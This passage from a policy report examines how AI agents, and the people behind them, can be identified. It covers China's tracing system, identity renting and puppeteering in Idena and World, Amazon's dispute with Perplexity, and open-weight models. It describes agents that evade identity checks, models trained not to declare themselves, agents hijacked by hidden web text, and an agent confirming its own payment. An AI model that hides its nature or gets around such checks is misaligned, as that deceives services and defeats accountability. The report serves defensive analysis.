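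The paper gave the third quarter of 2026 as the launch date, but it is unclear whether the launch took place. A separate state research body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had opened its own agent identity network to outside users by early October, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*, but that does not establish that the national layer had opened. He and colleagues have promised to report how often authorities trace an agent, if the government allows it, and not to treat a count of zero as proof of success, since it could mean either that the system deters misuse or that few people use it.

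### Seven Chinese standards

In June 2026, China also issued seven national standards for connecting agents. They cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find one another, interact and use tools, according to 卢 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*. Cao (2026), citing state television in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, reported that the standards are meant to create a unified identity framework for all AI agents. They are also meant to let companies reuse standard components instead of building their own.

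The standards are guidance, so they do not oblige anyone to register an agent. The standards committee's work on identity codes covers identifiers for both an agent's software package and a running instance. This is a practical way to handle copies, since 1,000 instances can have separate numbers and still share a package number. However, these identifiers do not show which instances share a goal or who is responsible for them.

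By late July, more than 2,000 agents in important industries had received codes, according to 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). That is enough to start testing the codes, but far fewer than Moltbook's 1.6 million agents. The operators of these first agents wanted to take part, so their agents are probably not the ones that investigators would struggle to trace.

### Law, guidance and plans

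The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically. These logs can help establish which system took an action, but they don't identify who is behind a stranger's agent. Many agents that a small group might use would also not count as high-risk.

California's SB 53, which is also law, requires the largest AI developers to assess the risk that a model will escape its developer's or user's control. Arbel and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to attribute an escape when a model runs as millions of instances. The law deals with developers, so it does not create a register of agent users.

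Other official measures are at an earlier stage:

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China | A central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, abilities and compliance certificates | Plan in a 2026 guide from the internet regulator |
| Singapore | Identity management that tracks each agent and establishes who is accountable for it | Government guidance |
| United States | Work on agent standards by NIST and its AI centre, including how identity and authorisation should apply to agents | Standards in development |
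| Australia | A study of the risks when agents from different organisations interact | Commissioned research with no commitment to act |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian study by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on. It also explains that a company cannot supply these standards alone, because no central authority governs everyone's agents on the open internet. A company can set rules for its own agents, and partners can agree on shared ones.

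Courts may have to deal with harmful agents before these standards are ready. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues report that the case followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. California could identify this defendant without a register, but if five people used a freely downloaded model on their own computers, suing its developer would not reveal who they were.

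### Keeping names for the courts

Registers could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone may use an agent to ask about an illness, or a small business may not want a large platform to know that it is comparing prices. If every agent had to reveal its principal, platforms and advertisers could link these activities to a name. He and colleagues share this concern and argue that companies have often exploited the identities people disclosed to them.

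They reply that an agent can be linked to a person without telling everyone who the person is. The register can keep the name sealed until an authority has a legal reason to open it. This answers the objection to disclosure by default, but the protection depends on who can unseal the name. In the Chinese system, both law-enforcement and judicial bodies can request a trace.

A country could enforce a stricter rule with threshold cryptography, which divides the ability to reveal a name among several key holders. If opening a record required any three of five key holders, two corrupt officials could not do it, even under orders. He and colleagues concede that this protects better against abuse than their own design, but object that a national system would be hard to run because lost keys or absent key holders could block a legitimate trace. The state would probably also appoint the key holders,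 so their independence would still depend on institutions.

Security researchers have long opposed systems that give authorities special access to private information, because they create an attractive target, add complexity and set a precedent that governments may extend. Splitting the records addresses much of the concern about a single target, but a government could still allow traces only for serious crimes at first and later for minor offences. He et al. conclude that a country should not adopt a system like theirs unless its courts can credibly restrain the authorities. They decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

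Sealed names also make it harder for victims to sue. The retired teacher could not look up the agent's principal herself. She would have to persuade an authority to start a trace, and it might not consider $5,000 worth the effort. If the agent was registered abroad, she would need help from a foreign authority too. Countries do not yet have agreements to recognise each other's agent identities, and He and colleagues argue that a state with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from states without them unless the requests meet its own legal standards. That would protect dissidents, but a group could exploit it by registering its agents in one country and using them to defraud people in another.

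## Lent, rented and bought identities

Five people can control 1,000 accounts on a site that allows one account per person if 995 others pass the check for them. This can happen even when the irises and passports are genuine and the cryptography holds, because the people who pass the check need not be the ones who control the accounts. According to *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on what it costs to gain influence through many identities, the guarantees of a system like World ID hold only to the extent that nobody can resell or share a credential or have an automated agent generate one.

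### Who controls a verified account

Suppose Ana has verified an account that someone else wants to use. She can lend it or rent it out, and take it back later. She can sell it to a buyer who expects to keep it. She can work for a puppeteer, who controls the account and pays her to come back whenever the service asks for a fresh check. Or she can act as a straw principal, keeping the account in her own name while someone else decides what it does.

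Honest delegation to an agent looks much the same from outside, since Ana again passes the check and leaves the rest to something else.

| Arrangement | Who passes the check | Who decides what the account does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending or renting | Ana | The borrower, for a time | Ana takes the account back |
| Sale | Ana, usually once | The buyer | Ana reclaims the identity, if the system lets her |
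| Puppeteering | Ana, as often as the service asks | The puppeteer | Ana stops turning up |
| Straw principal | Ana, in her own name | The person she fronts for | Ana, the bank or the police close the account |
| Honest delegation | Ana | Ana, through her agent | Ana withdraws the agent's permission |

If Ana sends an agent to the site, it takes up her own place there, so the site still counts people correctly. If she lends, rents out or sells her identity, the site treats an account that somebody else controls as Ana's independent voice.

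Sites usually can't tell whether a visitor is renting someone's identity or acting on that person's behalf. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a part of the web that admits only visitors for whom a person vouches. An issuer checks the person's EU wallet and signs a limited number of anonymous tokens, and the person's browser spends one for each session on a site. Porcelli treats a "renter", who sells the use of these tokens, as an adversary, but concedes that the design cannot tell a rented token from a delegated one. Because the tokens are anonymous, the site can't see whether the visitor is working for the person who received them.

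If the one issuer a site accepts gives everyone *k* tokens per period, each person can rent out at most *k* identities on that site in that period. With *k* = 1, Ana and the person renting her identity cannot both use the site in the same period. This limit requires wallets that give each person only one pseudonym at the issuer, which today's wallets do not. Ana also gives something up only if she wants to use the site herself. Someone in Jakarta who would never comment on an American telecoms rule loses nothing by renting out her place in the consultation.

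### Idena's puzzles and the people hired to solve them

The best-documented case of puppeteering comes from Idena, the blockchain project whose members solve puzzles at the same time to show that they are separate people. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) uses public transaction records and messages from the people involved to trace the project from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022.

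Every one to three weeks, at a time fixed in advance, members had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle was a set of pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Bots failed to create accounts this way during the study. The authors estimate from anecdotes that even unusually quick people could manage only two or three accounts.

Members who passed earned Idena's token, and could earn more by keeping a computer running as part of the network. The rewards varied with the token's price. They ranged from $1.60 to $98 per round, with a median of $14, and later in the period were roughly $2 to $14. Idena's founders wanted each person to have one vote and one reward.

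To prevent the sale of accounts, Idena also locked 20% of each account's earnings as a stake. Whoever held the account's secret key could withdraw the stake at any time, but doing so ended the account's verified status. A seller could therefore take a buyer's money, withdraw the stake and leave the buyer with a worthless account.

Operators got around this by hiring people instead of buying accounts from them. Members noticed accounts sending their earnings to the same address at the same moment, which suggested that one person held all the keys. Modified versions of Idena's software hid the key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a pool of more than 500 people, who received local currency for attending the sessions or recruiting others.

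The operators' margin could be large. The study gives two estimates of the work per round, about 15 minutes and 30 minutes. Even at 30 minutes, a $14 reward came to $28 an hour, compared with an estimated median wage of $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia.

### How 23 operators came to control 40% of the accounts

In March 2021, Idena stopped trying to suppress pools and let them register openly. An operator could now run one computer, called a node, for a whole pool, without needing anyone's secret key. Ohlhaver and colleagues express the effect on a pool's profit as follows:

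Before: *P* = *a*(*c* + *m* − *t* − *n*)

After: *P* = *a*(*c* + *m* − *t*) − *n*

Here *a* is the number of accounts, *c* and *m* are the rewards per account for solving puzzles and for running the network, *t* is the cost of a person's time and *n* is the cost of a node. A pool of 100 accounts now paid for one node instead of 100. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

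Researchers examined all 31 Idena pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. Transfers between the pools showed that some belonged to the same operator, which left 23 entities. By May 2022, these entities made up less than 0.6% of those in the network but controlled at least about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts. Idena had roughly 15,000 accounts at the time, so the 23 entities could appear as some 6,000 people.

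The evidence that operators controlled these accounts is stronger than the evidence that the people behind them were puppets. All 31 pools showed signs that the operator held members' keys, such as simultaneous transactions from many accounts. But a member who understood the system could also have handed over a key for convenience and trusted the operator to pay. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that this was rare because they found no advertising for such a service, no lawsuits and no complaints from members about unpaid shares. Operators who together held about 14% of accounts admitted paying people to attend, and an Egyptian operator posted footage of children taking part. For the remaining accounts, the case for puppeteering rests largely on the absence of advertising, lawsuits and complaints. The analysis also left out 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of accounts, so the true share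 could be higher.

An operator who holds 500 keys can cast 500 votes whether the members felt exploited or well served, so the difference matters little for a site that needs to count independent people.

According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, Idena filtered out bots but not humans who act like bots. These "puppets" perform a step on command without knowing what the account is for or controlling it. No puzzle or eye scan can detect them, because they are human. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that a system has to deal with collusion as well as fake people. Collusion is much harder to define, since families and trade unions also act together, often with everyone's full consent.

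Two of the three authors have a financial interest in Idena. Nikulin founded it and holds its token, and Berman also holds the token. Ohlhaver owns none and received no payment for the paper. Nikulin has little obvious reason to exaggerate how much of his own network a few operators had come to control, but Idena adopted a new design in May 2022, and the failure of the old one helps justify it. Outsiders can check the transaction records but can't easily check the private messages.

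### The trade in World accounts

World has enrolled more than a thousand times as many people as Idena did. Reports of a trade in World accounts began before its official launch in July 2023. That May, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* repeated a Chinese outlet's claim that merchants in Cambodia were offering iris scans for less than $30. The outlet did not establish whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had enrolled with them.

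World denied having a problem with black-market scans, but it told The Block that in "a few hundred instances" people had received incentives to sign up for a World ID that then went to someone else's app. The company revised its in-person sign-up process and replaced fixed QR codes with changing ones. A few hundred cases were well under 0.1% of the 1.7 million people enrolled at the time, but the figure covers only the cases World had detected.

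A year later, the practice was visible in a Singapore shopping mall. Sun and Chia (2024) reported on six visits in May and June for The Straits Times, in *Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*. Most of the people in the queue were migrant workers, and an agent helped each of them create an account. One worker said the workers received about S$45 each on average for handing over the account and its tokens. The agents did not appear to be directly affiliated with World.

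The buyers' S$45 paid for the tokens as well as the identity, so it is not the market price of a human identity. The workers said that World offered them less than S$100 worth of tokens, while one of the reporters qualified for about S$200 worth. If a worker's tokens were worth S$80, the agent made S$35 even if nobody ever used the identity. We therefore can't tell from the sale price what a worker would charge for the identity alone, or what a group that wanted 995 identities but no tokens would have to pay.

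Police in Singapore arrested five people over the trade in August 2024 and seized more than 200 mobile phones. Three of the five had allegedly recruited people to sign up on behalf of others, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024). By September, seven people were under investigation.

Similar reports came from Thailand in 2025. The Nation's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme, deletes 1.2m biometric records* (2025) describes organised groups who received money to have their eyes scanned so that others could claim the tokens. Police raided a Worldcoin exchange that October, according to Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics*. In January 2026, Thailand's Department of Special Investigation said in *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin*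 that it had found irregularities in the token distribution and had opened a special case. Neither The Nation nor the department gives the number of paid scans.

The most recent price is also the least reliable. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that there was a black market in verified World accounts. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* mentions a screenshot of accounts on sale for as little as $0.50. An asking price does not show that anyone bought an account or that it worked, and these accounts may never have involved an Orb scan.

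In all these cases, as in Idena, the system paid people to enrol, and the buyers wanted that money. Five people who want to sway a consultation would have to pay for identities with their own money. But the enrolment payments may also have made identities easier for them to get, because the payments helped create a network of recruiters and a stock of accounts.

### Authentication farms and hiring by software

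An authentication farm is a business whose workers pass human checks and hand the verified session or account to someone else, often software. By 2010, workers were already solving CAPTCHAs for as little as one dollar per thousand. A personhood credential is harder to farm, because a farm would need 995 workers to supply 995 accounts.

A group once needed recruiters, like those in Singapore, to find that many people. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. About a third had been submitted through software interfaces, which suggests automation but does not rule out a human behind them. The median pay was $25 per worker.

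Eight listings offered workers money to create accounts for someone else: $12 to $15 for an email and phone account, and $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. Four were for people to stand in for someone's professional identity, one at $60 an hour. Another five offered cryptocurrency, in some cases worth $3 to $5, for signing up to exchanges that verify identity. As with World's tokens, the buyer apparently wanted a bonus, in this case for referrals.

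Few of these offers led to a recorded hire. Workers had filled less than 3% of the 12,049 advertised places, although the median listing received 29 applications. One author completed a small social media task and was never paid.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) reports a larger snapshot of such markets from 31 May, in which 30.9% of 779 listings asked workers for proof of identity. Buyers can have honest reasons to ask, so this share does not measure trade in identities. But it suggests that workers would not find an improper request for identity documents unusual.

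### Straw principals

A straw principal differs from a puppet in that the service learns a name. A straw account holder passes a bank's identity check because the passport and face are their own. The Straits Times' *Jail for man linked to crime syndicate that controlled 70 bank accounts* describes a scheme that led banks in Singapore to believe that each account holder was the account's sole operator. The syndicate offered one man a monthly salary of 2,500 Malaysian ringgit to manage these account holders, so it evidently needed staff to control them. An AI agent could take over some of that work, such as sending reminders and payments.

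Know-your-agent checks have the same weakness. If a straw principal signs a mandate, the signature is real and the agent stays within its limits, but the payment record leads to a person who knew little about the purchase. He et al. acknowledge that tracing an agent through China's system can also lead to a specific legal person who is not the one responsible.

A straw principal's name still gives investigators somebody to question, and a bank can use it to close all of that person's accounts. A group that relies on straw principals therefore risks exposure each time it recruits one, whereas a buyer of anonymous credentials can stop dealing with a seller who doesn't know the buyer's name.

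### Letting the seller take the identity back

A deposit like Idena's works by making it hard for a buyer to trust the seller. Suppose an account earned $14 in each fortnightly round and the token's price held steady. Idena would lock $2.80 each time, or about $73 after a year. Anyone who bought the account for $50 would be trusting a stranger not to destroy it and withdraw the $73.

Puppeteering, rather than the sale of keys, became Idena's main problem, which suggests that the deposit deterred sales. An operator who pays a small wage after each round doesn't have to trust the worker for long, and a worker who never had the key can't withdraw anything. When people did have their keys, the deposit could still cause operators trouble. One complained of theft after a member had apparently taken the stake along with the pool's rewards. From March 2021, however, operators of registered pools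 could withdraw members' stakes themselves, which gave them power over the people they had recruited. The deposit works only if nobody but the verified person can withdraw it.

World planned a version that needs no deposit. Its white paper, as Ohlhaver and colleagues quote it, says people would be able to return to an Orb and have their World ID reissued, which would make a buyer's copy useless. A seller could then sell the same identity twice, and buyers who knew this would pay less. But the seller would have to know about reissue and be able to reach an Orb, which is difficult in a country that has ordered World to stop scanning. A buyer who needs the account for only one afternoon may not care whether the ID is reissued later. The feature was not yet available in December 2023, when the company called it a priority for the following year.

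In December 2020, Idena also began putting watermarks on its puzzles to warn hired solvers that someone else might control their accounts. Few people left their pools as a result, and Idena dropped the watermarks in August 2022. Some solvers may not have been able to read the warnings, and others may just have wanted the wage.

### Repeated face checks and expiry dates

If a service compares the user's face with the enrolment record at every login, a buyer cannot use Ana's account without her. In its white paper, World proposed doing this on the user's phone, but acknowledged that the phone might run the wrong code or supply untrustworthy camera input. A 2026 redesign added "human continuity", a check that the same person is present across sessions, according to Value The Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents*. This check also has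 to withstand the synthetic faces that already fool some selfie checks.

Even with a perfect face check, a buyer could pay Ana to look into the camera, so she would be renting out her identity instead of selling it. Idena's puzzles in effect checked repeatedly that a person was present, and operators built their business on hiring people to solve them.

The timing of checks might matter. Idena announced its sessions in advance, so an operator could gather everyone at the right hour. If a site asked for faces at random moments and allowed two minutes to respond, a group with 995 hired people would need nearly all of them within reach of a phone all day. That would make each identity much more expensive, but would lock out honest users who were asleep or at work. Idena never tried unannounced checks, so it provides no evidence on this.

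Expiry works in much the same way. If a credential lasts three months and renewal requires the original person, a buyer has to find and pay that person 40 times over a decade instead of once. Each renewal also gives the person a chance to ask for more money or refuse. Expiry does little to protect a vote or consultation that ends before the credential expires.

Cryptographers have proposed ways to make renting riskier without identifying honest users. Porcelli mentions tokens that reveal their owner if used more than a set number of times in one place. Another type would let a buyer steal the seller's secret, so anyone renting out an identity would risk losing it. The first type would not catch a person who rents out a single permitted use. The second deters people who value their credential, but a puppet who took part only for the wage has little to lose. Neither type is a standard yet,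 and EU wallets would need new cryptography to support them.

### Counting a pool as one participant

One of Idena's measures did restrain the operators' political power by giving each registered pool one vote, however many accounts it contained. In May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts held about 61% of accounts but only about 2.4% of votes. Accounts outside any pool had about 89% of votes, and that majority was able to vote for the redesign.

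The operators had accepted this because they wanted money and registering saved them some. Members could leave a pool and regain their separate votes after three rounds, so an operator who cared about a particular vote could have split up the pool in time. A group trying to sway a consultation wants the votes, so it would have no reason to register as a pool.

Ohlhaver and colleagues would go further and give more weight to proposals that win support from people who usually disagree. A thousand accounts that always agree would then add little weight. But a site would need to know a lot about how its users normally behave or whom they know, which is hard if people use a separate pseudonym for each service. A group with capable agents could also have its accounts express different opinions for months before using them to support the same proposal.

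### Penalties for lenders

Singapore punishes people who lend their identities and people who deal in them. In November 2025, prosecutors charged three men with handing over access to their bank accounts, which criminals had allegedly used to launder millions of dollars, according to The Vibes' *Trio charged in Singapore for aiding scam syndicates through bank accounts* (2025). Singapore Law Watch's *Jail for man linked to syndicate that abused govt related systems* describes a man who used his own Singpass, the national digital identity, to approve transactions for a syndicate in return for payment. In April 2026, a court sentenced a man to more than four years in prison for financing a syndicate that sold anonymous messaging accounts to scammers, as Lum (2026) reported in *Jail term upped for man who financed syndicate*.

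These cases show that the authorities can catch some lenders, but not how many other people the penalties deterred from lending. Criminals were evidently still finding willing lenders.

The law fits personhood credentials less well. In the World case, police suspected people of providing payment services without a licence, which carries a fine of up to S$125,000, up to three years in prison, or both. According to *7 under police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (Wong, 2024), the deputy prime minister explained that World itself does not perform a payment service, but people who trade its accounts and tokens as a business may. This offence is easier to apply to dealers than to a migrant worker who sells one account, though the police warned that sellers would be liable if others used their accounts for crime. The offence might not cover trade in a credential that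 comes with no tokens.

Prosecutors also have to find the lender. A bank can identify the holder of an account that a syndicate used, but a personhood credential gives a site only a pseudonym. Singapore's police had reports from the public, and the recruiters were working at physical Orbs. It would also be hard for Singapore to prosecute a lender in Cambodia.

A site can ban the pseudonym, which shuts the lender out of that site for as long as the credential lasts. This penalizes her only if she wants to use the site herself. Losing the credential everywhere would be a stronger deterrent, but the site would have to tell the issuer which credential to cancel. It can't do this in Porcelli's design, because the site never learns who obtained the token and the issuer never learns where anyone used it.

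## Agents that never identify themselves

A group doesn't need to borrow an identity if it can skip the check. A credential shows that somebody approved the agent carrying it, but a site's operator learns very little when a visitor has none. The visitor could be a person, an honest customer's agent whose supplier never registered it, or one of the 1,000 accounts that five people run.

Suppose a shop gets 10,000 visits a day, of which 9,000 come from people, 500 from agents that identify themselves and 500 from agents that don't. Credential checks would identify only the 500 visits from declared agents, which the shop probably had the least reason to worry about. The other 9,500 visits look alike, so refusing them all would turn away the shop's human customers. To refuse only the undeclared agents, the shop would have to detect them. A detector that caught 90% of these agents and wrongly flagged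 2% of people would block 450 agent visits and 180 human ones, and let the other 50 agent visits through.

### Rewarding identification or requiring it

A voluntary check rewards agents that identify themselves, for example with faster service or fewer declined payments, while a mandatory check refuses everyone who fails it. Operators join a voluntary check if they value the reward more than staying unidentified. A company that sells a shopping agent loses little by signing the agent's requests. But if a group uses agents to pose as 1,000 separate people, identifying them would defeat its plan, so faster service will not persuade it to join.

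Most existing schemes for agents are voluntary. The card networks' protocols help a shop recognise approved agents, but the shop can still sell to visitors who present no signature. World's AgentKit is optional, and so is registering an agent in China's national system. Mandatory checks exist mainly for people. Banks have to verify their customers, and an artist can reserve tickets that only verified humans can buy.

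A site cannot easily make a check mandatory for agents alone, because an operator can let the site assume that an agent is a person. To catch such agents, the site would have to test its human visitors as well. It could demand a personhood credential from everyone, but few people have one, and the credential would not show whether its holder or an agent was using the site.

A law could require operators to declare their agents. Companies with a reputation and assets would mostly comply. Prosecutors could charge anyone who hid an agent, but they would have to discover the agent first.

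### Why an agent can look like its user

When Ana logs in to a shop, the shop gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request so that she stays logged in. An agent that runs in a cloud company's browser sends its requests from another machine, and its supplier can sign them. If the agent works inside Ana's own browser, its requests carry her cookie and come from her computer over her home connection.

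Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, warns in his briefing for senior leaders, *Know Your Agent*, that a service may receive the same cookies, device signals and app traffic from an agent as from the person it works for (Loosemore, August 2026). A valid login is therefore evidence of who controls the account but doesn't prove that a human performed the action.

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, works this way. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a US appeals court's account of what happens when a user asks Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, to find something on Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer requests the pages. According to a brief from the Electronic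 Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The site can still look for signs of automation in the visitor's behaviour, such as how the pointer moves. In the CAPTCHA tests described earlier, the best agent did much worse when its movements also had to fit the task. But Loosemore points out that detecting automation does not show whether the customer authorised it.

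Nobody has a good count of undeclared agents. Visits to US shops from links in generative AI services grew by 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but Loosemore notes that most of these visits came from people using AI to research a purchase. The growth began from a tiny base.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon has tried to keep Comet's agent out with technical barriers and a lawsuit. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet that got around it. In a letter dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" its attempts to identify the agent and of putting customers' data at risk.

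Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping on a person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity answered that passwords stayed on users' devices and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Amazon had a commercial reason to object because it was developing its own shopping agents.

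On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using the agent to shop on Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. In a know-your-agent check, a mandate can likewise prove that Ana sent the agent, but not that the shop has agreed to deal with it.

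The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused it about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on 4 August. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, so it is the customer, not Perplexity, who accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason.

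The ruling is narrow. The judges said, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and said Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

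Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The dispute has since returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

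The appeals court's reasoning would treat five people who ran their own agent as the ones accessing the site. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue users. That reasoning would in principle make the group easier to sue than Perplexity was, but Amazon would first have to identify the five people, whereas it already knew where to find Perplexity, a company that advertises its browser.

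### When identifying an agent gets it blocked

Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the day before it filed the new complaint. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from the agent, and Meta had declined.

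Amazon recognised Muse, so an agent that does not identify itself can sometimes be detected. But Muse is a mass-market product, which Amazon's engineers can install and study. They cannot do that with a tool that five people wrote for themselves, and such a tool may visit too rarely to reveal a pattern.

Amazon's policy also gives suppliers a reason not to identify their agents. Amazon told Perplexity that all agents had to act transparently in its store, and that Comet's agent was not allowed there. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, which makes it one of the easiest agents to block.

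Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That is a fair rule for companies that want a lasting relationship, but under it a shop can't expect agents to identify themselves if doing so mostly gets them refused. Honest suppliers may stop sending agents to the shop, while less honest ones may keep sending them without signing their requests.

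### Limiting the action, whoever performs it

Loosemore advises organisations to prepare for a future in which agents declare themselves and for one in which many do not. If an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service should check that evidence and keep a record. The service should also limit any action with serious consequences, whether or not it can tell who is acting. Loosemore suggests capping spending, asking the person for fresh confirmation, issuing a receipt and providing a way to undo the action.

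A bank could let any logged-in session pay familiar companies up to $500 a day. For a new payee, it could ask Ana to confirm on her phone and hold the money overnight. These limits work the same way whether Ana is clicking, her agent is, or hidden text on a web page has hijacked the agent, so the bank doesn't have to tell which is happening. However, the confirmation has to reach Ana through something the agent cannot operate, because an agent that can read her messages and tap buttons on her phone could confirm its own payment.

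Limits of this kind protect an account holder from an agent or a thief. They are weaker against a group that controls the accounts, because the service sends the confirmations to the group, which also has no wish to undo its own actions. A daily cap of $500 per account still lets 1,000 accounts move $500,000 a day. The service could cap the total for all customers, but the group might then use up the allowance before honest customers got any. A cap per person would solve this, but the service would again need a way to count each person only once.

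Some actions are harmless one at a time but matter in bulk. Loosemore mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. The cases he found involve people, campaigns and professionals using AI, not agents acting on their own. A personhood check would not have reduced the number of objections if each came from a different homeowner. Loosemore concedes that know-your-agent checks will not deal with all of the pressure from actions taken in bulk.

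An organisation can also change how it uses the submissions. The campaign behind the fake net neutrality comments aimed for a large number of comments. If officials looked only for arguments they had not yet considered, a thousand comments making the same point would count no more than one, though officials would still have to read or sort them all. This approach would not work for an election, which is decided by counting votes.

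Loosemore writes mainly about agents that act for individual citizens and consumers, so he doesn't claim to offer a defence against a hostile group. He thinks early payment schemes suggest how signed instructions, restricted payments and records could fit together. He does not know whether this approach will work for benefits, health or housing.

### Models on the group's own computers

A company that hosts a model can ask its customers who they are, sign their agents' requests and close accounts. A group can avoid these controls by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found in November 2025 that open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability, and that the gap had narrowed.

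Developers could try to build identification into the model, for instance by training it to announce that it is an AI agent. The group could probably train it not to. Bengio and colleagues describe techniques for making models resist harmful modification, but other researchers reversed these techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. The group could also leave the model unchanged and write a program that deletes the announcement before it reaches the website.

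The group needs suitable computers, and larger models need expensive ones, but a shop that sells the group a graphics card can't know what the card will run. A requirement to register agents would depend on the group registering them voluntarily, since no hosting company would have a customer record to hand over.

### Payments between self-held wallets

An agent can also pay without a bank account. A single private key controls the basic kind of account on the Ethereum blockchain, as Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Web 4.0*. Software can create such keys freely, so five people can give each of 1,000 agents its own wallet and let it pay through a payment protocol such as x402.

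A newer kind of account runs code that can enforce rules such as a spending limit or an expiry date. Setting up a simple one takes about 18 times as much computation as an ordinary transfer, so the network fee is also about 18 times as high at the same price per unit of computation. This makes each account more expensive but does not tie it to a person. The owner also chooses the rules, so they can protect a group from a faulty agent but don't protect other people from the group.

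Blockchain payments leave a public record. If one wallet funded 1,000 others, an investigator could see the connection, much as researchers found Idena's operators through transfers between pools. The investigator would then know that one operator probably controlled the wallets, but not who that operator was.

### What an ERC-8004 listing shows

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard that lets agents find one another. It defines registries for an agent's identity, its reputation and the validation of its work. The Defiant reported in March 2026 that the number of agents using the standard had grown from 337 at the start of the year to nearly 130,000.

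The figure of 130,000 counts agents, which could belong to 130,000 people or to a few hundred. An identity entry gives an agent a lasting identifier that others can look up, so a user can check whether she is dealing with the same translation agent as last week. But the standard does not require proof that a different human is behind each entry, so an operator with 1,000 keys can create 1,000 entries.

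Reputation does not solve the problem either, because a group could have its agents hire and praise one another, which is a Sybil attack on the reputation registry. A buyer can avoid this by trusting only reviews from people she already knows, but then she learns little about strangers from the registry. A tool like AgentKit would let a site count the humans behind agents, but only for agents that use the tool.

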